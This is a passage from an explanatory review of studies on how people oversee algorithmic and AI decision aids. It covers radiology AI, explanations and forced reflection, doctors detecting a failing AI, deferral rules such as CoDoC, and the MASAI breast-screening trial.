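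| Effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost cancel out, which matches the lack of improvement on average. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more might not help, because in the bottom row of the table, giving its prediction more weight would take them further in the wrong direction.

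The researchers had not preregistered this analysis of updating, but a model in which radiologists made both mistakes fitted the data much better than models in which they allowed for the overlap. The study used expert opinions as the correct answers, though the main results held under several other definitions. CheXpert, which dates from 2019, did not use patients' histories. A system that did would leave radiologists with less private information to contribute.

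The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's reading would be more accurate than 86% of them. Because the radiologists fell so far short of this ideal, the researchers recommend having either the AI or an unaided radiologist decide most cases.

### Who benefits from the AI

The AI improved the performance of 48% of the radiologists. In a *Nature Medicine* analysis of 140 radiologists from the same experiment, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not reliably use either to decide who should get the AI. The radiologists in the sample had 1 to 45 years of experience, and about half of those surveyed had used AI tools before (Rajpurkar, 2024, *Reporting Summary*).

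This can be consistent with the mammography experiment, in which experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice. A radiologist who relies on her own reading may avoid some of the AI's mistakes but also miss some of its corrections.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the data with all 227 radiologists and measured how well they knew their own limits by comparing each one's average confidence with their accuracy when working without the AI. Someone who is 95% confident on average but right 88% of the time has a gap of 7 points. Radiologists with smaller gaps improved more with the AI than others of similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists improved more than others with similar gaps.

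Both patterns make sense, because a less accurate radiologist has more errors to correct, and one who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to defer to the prediction. Comparing radiologists by accuracy alone partly hides these patterns, because the less accurate ones also tended to judge their own accuracy worse.

The differences were small. Average accuracy across 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI, and a radiologist whose confidence gap was one standard deviation smaller gained about half a percentage point more. The result was not statistically significant under some other reasonable measures of the gap, or in a subsample of 140 radiologists. Martin also co-authored the earlier study of non-experts that first reported the pattern. To test for the pattern among its own staff, a hospital would have to record their confidence and accuracy without the AI, since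 it would learn little from their years of experience.

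## Do explanations or forced reflection make people better overseers?

Designers have tried to reduce both overreliance and underreliance on algorithms. Some designs show people explanations or the algorithm's uncertainty to help them spot bad advice. Others make people think about the case before they can follow the advice. In most experiments, these designs changed how much people followed an algorithm, but they seldom made people better at knowing when to follow it.

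### Six ways to present a risk score

Green and Chen tested six formats in the 2019 experiment behind their three criteria for using an algorithm. They asked 1,156 laypeople to predict whether defendants would break the terms of release, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 profiles in one format. The percentages below show how much of the gap between unaided people and the score alone each format closed.

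| Format | What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction | The profile and the score | 46% | 68% |
| Default | The same, with the score already selected as the answer | similar | similar |
| Explanation | The same as Prediction, plus the facts that most raised or lowered the score | similar | similar |
| Update | The profile only, then the score and a chance to revise | 60% | 82% |
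| Feedback | The same as Prediction, plus the real outcome after each answer | 1% | 33% |

"Similar" means that the results did not differ significantly from those for Prediction.

Answering before seeing the algorithm's score worked best, but most of the benefit was already present in people's first answers. The Update group's first answers were better than the Baseline group's answers, which accounts for about 70% of the Update group's total improvement on bail and 75% on loans. Green and Chen suggest that seeing scores for earlier cases had trained participants to judge risk. If so, the benefit depends on the algorithm being good enough to learn from.

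Feedback did worst because it pushed people towards extreme answers. A defendant either breaks the terms or doesn't, and after seeing the first outcome many participants began to answer 0% or 100%. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, an answer of 30% scores 0.79 on average under the study's scoring formula, while an answer of 0% scores 0.70. Berger and colleagues' evidence that feedback may help came from a wider range of tasks, so the form of the feedback probably matters. A court could tell judges what share of the defendants they rated at 30% went on to break the terms, instead of reporting one outcome at a time.

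Only the Explanation format led people to rely more on the score when it was more accurate, and only in the loan task. In the bail task, people who saw explanations relied less on the score when it was more accurate. This is a demanding test, since whether a 30% score looks accurate for one defendant depends partly on luck. But participants also failed to judge the score's accuracy over all 40 cases. Among people given the Update format, which produced the best predictions, those who had seen more accurate scores tended to rate the algorithm as less accurate.

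### Explanations can persuade people of wrong answers

Many earlier studies found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone got 51% right and the AI got 87%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing about its reasoning.

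Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

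On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but showing explanations did not help significantly more than showing only a recommendation with a confidence figure. Accuracy on beer reviews was 89% without an explanation and 88% with one. Replacing the software's highlights with phrases a researcher had picked by hand made no significant difference either.

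This average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on correct advice cancels a five-point loss on wrong advice.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to discount the AI's advice after seeing some obvious errors.

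The researchers also tried explanations that made the case for the AI's two most likely answers, rather than only the top one, when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their final answers were no more accurate, possibly because people who doubted the AI still couldn't work out the right answer.

### Seeing inside a simple model

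Some researchers argue that people should use models simple enough to understand, which would make separate explanations unnecessary. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same price predictions, but only some participants saw the model's formula, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

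People who saw a model's formula, which used two facts about each apartment, were much better at guessing what the model would predict than people given a black-box model that used eight. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than the black-box group did, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula also made a serious error harder to correct. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The researchers suspect that participants were so busy with the numbers that they overlooked the odd layout.

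Two further experiments supported this explanation. In one, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, an on-screen note pointed out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Designers may therefore help more by pointing out what is unusual about a case than by showing how the model works.

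### When explanations make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations failed in earlier studies because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a long passage to check an explanation might as well answer the question herself, or save effort by accepting the AI's answer. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

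chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the error > cost of checking

The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. For some participants, the screen also highlighted the AI's path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line instead of solving the maze.

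In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. People could easily solve a small maze without help, but following the highlighted path saved them a lot of work in a large one.

The format of the explanation mattered too. When participants read the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), they followed wrong advice about as often as people with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.

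People also checked more when correct answers were worth more. They followed wrong advice less often when each correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, catching every error is worth, on average, 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. This could be a problem for oversight of very accurate systems, because people would have little reason to check them. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, catching every error would be worth one cent per maze even at the higher rate.

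The maze results show why some explanations work, but few real decisions can be checked the way a maze can. A person can verify a maze answer by checking that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A bail algorithm can list the facts that raised a defendant's score, but a judge can't use that list to check whether the defendant will miss court. Payment may also matter less in professional work, since paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference in the chest X-ray experiment.

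### Making people think before they follow advice

Some designs try to make people check more by adding steps that interrupt quick judgement and prompt more careful thought. Psychologists call these steps *cognitive forcing functions*. Hospitals use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of forcing people to reflect on AI advice, with 199 participants recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute that was lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation. One design asked people to answer before they saw the advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with showing the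 advice immediately and with giving no advice.

The AI was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the questions because it overlooked the one with the most carbohydrate. The bottom two rows show the published averages for picking the right ingredient, and the top row is inferred from them.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
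| Advice wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, forced reflection more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much better on those questions with no AI. Forced reflection did not significantly change overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. If the rates in the table stayed the same with a more accurate AI, forced reflection would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was wrong in fewer than about a fifth of cases. That threshold is rough because the drop in accuracy when the advice was right is small and uncertain. Forced reflection could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

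The researchers also used a questionnaire to check whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy demanding mental work. When the advice was wrong, forcing helped both those who enjoy such work and those who don't to find the right ingredient. But the share who also chose the best substitute rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it and only from 3% to 6% among the others, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. A reviewer who dislikes the extra effort may do the forced step and then put little thought into the rest of the decision.

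Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, though chance could explain those differences. Across all the designs with an AI, people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A firm that chose a design by user satisfaction might therefore let more errors through.

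### Doctors using an AI that gets worse

The meal study tested laypeople with an AI whose accuracy stayed the same. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice a medical AI failing, and whether answering first would help them. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

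Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise. All learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers had edited its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

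Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block, which was worse than following the AI, and 58% correct in the last. In the three later blocks, their final answers were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the first answers of the group that answered before seeing its advice. The accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly, so harder recordings don't explain the decline.

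Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, people who answered before seeing its advice got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. There were only two possible answers, so the final answers of those who answered first matched the wrong advice 48% of the time. With only 24 people in each group, this is better evidence that answering first failed to help than that it does harm.

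Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's falling reliability without being prompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes. The doctors' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

This may explain why answering first helped with the meal photographs but not with the heart sounds. Someone who disagreed with the meal AI could look at the photograph again and see the ingredient the AI had missed. A doctor who disagreed with the heart-sound AI could replay the recording, but the AI gave no reason she could check. She had to choose between her own uncertain impression and a system she believed was 96% accurate. The published procedure also doesn't include telling participants the right answer.

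A real AI might fail more slowly or only for some patients. Doctors in a clinic would know more about each patient but have less time. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so the study can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the wrong advice.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor AI systems across many cases instead of leaving doctors to notice a failure. Saving doctors' first answers would make this easier. Suppose doctors are right about 80% of recordings and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, the share of recordings on which doctors disagreed with it would rise from 26% to 50%. One doctor might not notice that change over ten patients, but a hospital could easily see it over several hundred. Answering first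 could therefore help with monitoring even if it doesn't improve the doctor's own decisions.

### Showing how uncertain the algorithm is

A confidence display is meant to draw people's attention to the cases the algorithm is most likely to get wrong. To do this, it needs reliable confidence figures. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's figures before using them, because the original ones did not match how often the model was right.

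Their review tasks show how much such a display can help. They divided each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence:

| AI's confidence | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Higher half | 24 | 1 |
| Lower half | 18 | 7 |

A person who checked only the half of the reviews where the AI was least confident would see seven of its eight errors. They would still have to judge each of those reviews, because reversing every answer in that half would correct seven errors and create 18 new ones.

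How much the display itself helps is less clear. Everyone with AI help in Bansal's study saw the confidence figure, so its effect can't be separated from that of the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested this directly by adding a confidence figure to the explanation whenever the meal AI was unsure. The addition made no significant difference to people's accuracy.

A *prediction set* expresses uncertainty by listing every label that remains plausible, instead of giving one answer. Designers choose how often the list should contain the correct label. To get a 95% rate, they could take 999 past cases with known answers, record the probability that the model gave to the correct label in each, and use the 50th lowest as a cut-off. For a new case, the list includes every label whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

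For example, suppose the cut-off is 10%, and the model gives a patient a 55% chance of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure, 8% of cancer and 7% of something else. The list would contain pneumonia and heart failure. If the model instead gave pneumonia 94%, the list would contain only pneumonia. A doctor can see from the length of the list which patients need more thought.

A doctor who is given a list of possible diagnoses still has to choose one. Suppose the model's top answer is right 80% of the time, the list contains the right answer 95% of the time, and the doctor always picks from the list. She will get the other 5% of cases wrong, so she will do better than the model only if she picks correctly from more than 84% of the lists that contain the right answer (0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84).

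The 95% rate is an average over all patients, so the lists could contain the correct diagnosis 99% of the time for common illnesses and much less often for rare ones. The rate also holds only if new patients resemble the past cases. If a faulty microphone distorted heart sounds, the lists could stay as short but contain the correct diagnosis less often.

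## Should the machine choose which cases a person sees?

The designs described so far leave a person to decide, case by case, whether to follow the algorithm, and most people do this badly. Deferral removes that choice by having the system decide which cases a person sees. In simulations, deferral has often done better than either the person or the algorithm alone. Researchers have run few tests with real people, and in the largest trial, of breast screening in Sweden, a radiologist still looked at every scan.

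### How a deferral rule works

A deferral system needs a predictor, which gives an answer for each case, and a rule that either accepts the answer or passes the case to a person. The obvious rule is to pass on the cases where the predictor's confidence is lowest. Computer scientists have studied such rules since the 1950s, usually by assigning the same penalty to every case passed on.

A fixed cost ignores the fact that people find some cases harder than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore proposed choosing the predictor and the rule to minimise the errors of the whole system:

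total loss = predictor's loss on the cases it keeps + person's loss on the cases passed + c × number of cases passed

Here c is the cost of a person's time for one case. If every error counts as a loss of 1, the best rule is to pass a case when

chance that the predictor is wrong − chance that the person is wrong > c

A rule based only on the predictor's confidence leaves out the second term. Madras and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. The rule would pass those cases to a doctor, which is a mistake if the doctor is even worse at detecting them. The figures below are invented.

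| Type of case | Cases | Model right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale marks | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Dark moles | 100 | 80 | 95 |

The model alone gets 140 of the 200 cases right, and the doctor alone gets 145. If the system passes the pale marks, where the model's confidence is lowest, to the doctor, the total is 130, lower than either alone. If it passes the dark moles instead, the total is 155. Each dark mole passed avoids 0.15 errors on average, so this is worthwhile if the doctor's time per case is valued at less than 0.15 of an error.

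Madras and colleagues had no suitable records of real decisions, so they trained a second model to stand in for the person. In one test, the predictor estimated which defendants would reoffend, and the stand-in was also given data on who had gone on to commit a violent crime. The researchers then reversed the stand-in's answers on younger defendants 30% of the time, which made it less accurate overall than the predictor. The best deferral systems still did better than both, because they sent the stand-in more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. This shows that a less accurate person can still be useful, but no real judge has private information as good as knowing who will commit a violent crime.

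### Training the predictor and the rule together

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that a model should be trained differently when a person will handle some of the cases. Suppose a simple model can learn to read either adults' or children's X-rays well, but not both. If the doctor is excellent with adults, the model should specialise in children, even if most patients are adults. A model trained on everyone would be mediocre at both, and a rule added later for deferring cases to the doctor couldn't fix that.

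One method adds the label "defer", which passes the case to a person, to the model's choices. Training rewards the correct label, and also rewards "defer" whenever the person answered that example correctly. Designers can reduce the reward for the correct label on examples the person gets right, so that the model is fitted more closely to the examples the person gets wrong. In 200 simulated datasets with two groups of cases, removing that reward entirely made the system 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the predictor first and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the person's. With the full reward, the method was only as accurate as that alternative, because the model was too simple to fit all the cases and also adapt to the person.

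In another test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a typical online worker by drawing from labels that real workers had given to small photographs. The workers had sorted the photographs into ten categories, such as cats and horses, with about 50 workers labelling each photograph.

| | Overall accuracy | Share of images the model kept | Accuracy on those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 95.2% | none | – |
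| Separate training, comparing confidence | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |
| "Defer" label | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |

The "defer" label raised accuracy by about one point and halved the worker's load. Comparing confidence saved more work but was no more accurate than the worker alone.

Combining a classifier with a human reviewer can also produce less fair decisions than either would make alone. In a simulation by Mozannar and Sontag, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.23 between the two rates. The simulated reviewer's gap was only 0.03, but when the confidence comparison decided which tweets the reviewer saw, the whole system's gap rose to 0.45. An agency therefore has to measure fairness on the final decisions.

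*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) identifies three practical obstacles to these methods. They often treat all errors as equally costly, require people's answers for every training case, and ignore limits on how many cases staff can handle. The paper proposes a method that needs only one expert's answer per case and assigns cases within a workload limit. If an office finds 300 cases worth passing to a person but has staff for only 100, it should pass the 100 on which a person is expected to reduce costs most. These may not be the 100 on which the model's predictions are least certain.

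### CoDoC

Hospitals often buy AI systems that they can't retrain. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a tool from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind that adds a rule for when to defer to a clinician, without changing the AI system. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. It uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate at each score. It typically accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high and passes the cases in between to the clinician.

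*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested CoDoC on old mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women in England. Two radiologists had read each woman's scan, with a third opinion where necessary. In the table, *sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the method caught, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

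| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, passing cases to that team | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The sensitivities are low partly because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including some that may not have been visible on the scan. CoDoC matched the radiologists on cancers caught and reduced readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The researchers say in their summary that it also reduced false positives by 25%, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

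CoDoC also passed women over 70 to the radiologist more often, even though it never received their ages. The AI was less reliable for these women, and CoDoC recovered much of the lost accuracy but did not do better than the radiologist.

The method was less useful when the AI was much better than the clinicians. Dvijotham and colleagues tried it with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka. It improved on three of the systems but not on the two most accurate ones. To see whether a better rule could have helped, they fitted a rule with up to ten separate ranges of scores to the same cases they tested it on. Even with these advantages, the rule barely improved on the two best systems. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before adopting deferral.

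All these results come from opinions that doctors had already recorded. The English radiologists had read the scans during their normal work, and nobody had removed the easy ones. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as "purely theoretical" and say none of it took place in a real clinic.

### A test with real fact-checkers

In a newer experiment, people decided only the cases that the system passed to them. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true.

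The researchers first measured how often people were right after seeing each level of probability. When the AI was confident about a statement, people were right less often than the AI, mainly because they were too confident in their own opinions. When the AI was unsure, people did better than it did. This suggested that the AI should decide the statements it was confident about and people should decide the rest.

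A second round tested this design against four others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, had planned for 2,000 participants to judge eight statements under each design. As predicted, the best design let the AI decide the confident cases and passed the others to people along with the AI's probability. But showing people that probability made no significant difference. Almost all the benefit came from choosing who decided rather than from giving people advice. Predictions based on the first round were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy for all five designs.

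When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability improved accuracy. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability. So an organisation that isn't allowed to automate any decisions would still benefit from showing people the AI's advice.

The benefit of deferral may shrink as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. The best design would still pass some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate assumes that people would be as accurate at each probability the model assigns as they had been with GPT-4o. If the statements that a stronger model is unsure about are also harder for people, even that small gain might disappear.

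### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence from ordinary medical practice comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, in which an AI system decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every scan in Swedish screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* found that adding a second reader in a Dutch screening programme raised the number of cancers detected from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 scans, and the share of women called back for further tests from 3.0% to 3.6%. Each extra cancer detected took roughly 1,250 extra readings, so a programme could save a lot of work if it could identify which scans needed a second reader.

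In the MASAI trial, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the scan, and others grew afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so a good programme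 should have few of them.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures in the first row follow from the interval cancers and the sensitivities. They match the 29% increase in detected cancers reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI group also needed 44% less reading work. If "work" means the number of readings, about 12% of the women in that group had two readers.

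The researchers designed the trial to test *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, so the rate of interval cancers with AI had to be less than 1.2 times the usual rate, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. The estimated ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly passed. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's headline was "fewer missed cancer cases".

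Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, but the increase is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation makes it likely that the two groups started with about the same number of cancers. If they did, most of the extra cancers found would otherwise have stayed undiagnosed until at least the next screening. Finding them early may have saved some women from more serious disease, but others might never have caused harm, and detecting either kind raises sensitivity. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59), which is encouraging, but the researchers present these counts only as a description.

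The trial supports reducing the number of readers for low-risk scans, but it can't show what would happen with no reader, because at least one radiologist read every scan. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers says the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls for studies of later screening rounds and of cost. Later rounds could help show how many of the extra cancers the AI had simply found earlier.

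The trial also cannot separate the benefit of sending scans to the right number of radiologists from the benefit of marking suspicious areas. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers, or drawn their attention away from unmarked areas, as they seemed to in the pilot study described earlier. To find out, researchers would need one group in which the AI only chose the number of radiologists and another in which it only marked the scans.

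### Letting the person and the AI judge separately

Another way to avoid the problems of advice is to have the person and the AI judge every case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues call this a hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). It resembles the usual practice in breast screening, with an AI in place of one of the first two readers.

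The researchers tested separate judgement on ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrests and other subjects. They combined the AI's answers with answers people had given without AI, then compared the results with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

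The gain came from cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed. The researchers' averages imply these figures for every 1,000 cases:

| | Cases | Correct with AI advice | Correct with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| All disagreements | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who received advice usually kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. A second person, with no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI much more often. This overturned some correct first answers but corrected more wrong ones, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

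However, always siding with the AI would also have given 210 correct answers. On average, then, separate judgement did better than giving people advice but only about as well as letting the AI decide alone. Results varied between datasets. An organisation might still prefer the method because at least one person has independently reached every final decision.

A simple formula shows when the method should do better than the AI. If a person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all the errors are independent, then

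accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. If h and a are both 80%, the method is right 89.6% of the time. For the fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier, with people at 51% and the AI at 87%, the formula gives only about 70%, because the second person was barely better than chance. In practice, errors also overlap, which reduces the gain. Berger and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person sided with the AI slightly more than half the time.

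The method also needs more human work. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas CoDoC would have reduced the number of readings by two-thirds. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for disagreements, so that a senior doctor would see only the cases where a junior doctor and the AI disagreed. In their data, the least accurate third of people gained 17 points over AI advice when someone from the most accurate third settled the disagreements. Some of that gain may be luck, since the researchers seem to have ranked people by the same answers they then combined.

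No one in these datasets knew they were settling a disagreement. A senior doctor who received only disputed cases would know that the AI and a colleague had disagreed, and this might change how she judged the cases.

### Separate roles in radiology

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, have argued that radiology should stop relying on AI mainly as an adviser. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their editorial. They say that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI over their own judgment, and that unclear workflows and worries about liability make this worse. Rajpurkar also co-authored Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, which found that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average.

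In an editorial, Rajpurkar and Topol propose three ways to divide the work. The AI could go first, for example by summarising a patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist could go first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the hospital could allocate cases, with the AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest. A hospital could switch between these arrangements, perhaps using AI first for chest X-rays overnight and having radiologists go first when they are teaching. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and the evidence for allocating cases is still too limited to justify skipping the pilots.

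One objection is that radiologists would see difficult cases all day. Easy cases give people a rest and keep them in practice at recognizing what is normal. Difficult cases also take longer, so the drop in the number of readings can exaggerate the time saved. If an AI takes over the easiest 70% of cases, and each remaining case takes twice as long as an easy one, the radiologist's working time falls by 54%. The fact-checking experiment can't show how people would cope with a constant run of difficult cases, because each participant judged only a few statements under each design.

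The mix of cases the person sees also changes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and an AI clears 800 women, one of whom has cancer. The radiologist then sees 200 women, of whom nine have cancer, so the rate among her cases rises from 1% to 4.5%. Suppose she notices a sign that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, and unrelated to what the AI detected. The sign used to mean a 9% chance of cancer, but now it means 32%. If she still judges it as she used to, she may send home women who need more tests. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues point out that earlier deferral methods ignored such changes in people's beliefs and effort. A doctor's past accuracy may therefore not predict her accuracy once a rule based on it is in use.

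The most serious objection is that nobody checks the cases the AI keeps, so nobody can catch its errors there. A person giving final approval might miss many of those errors but could still catch some. The hospital also stops learning whether its doctors would now do better than the AI on those cases, so it can't tell when the deferral rule has become outdated.

Having people check a random sample of the cases the machine decides itself would help with both problems, if errors are common enough to find. If a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 5% of the claims it decides, checking 200 of them should find about ten mistakes. But if an AI misses cancer in one of every 2,000 women it clears, checking 1,000 scans would find a missed cancer at most about half the time. A screening programme would also have to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and that would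 take two years.

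## Does human review make algorithmic decisions fairer?

Agencies often keep a person in the decision partly to prevent discrimination, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In one Pennsylvania county, child-protection workers' decisions had a much smaller racial gap than their risk score alone would have produced. In a European experiment, however, professionals followed discriminatory advice about hiring and lending as readily as fair advice.

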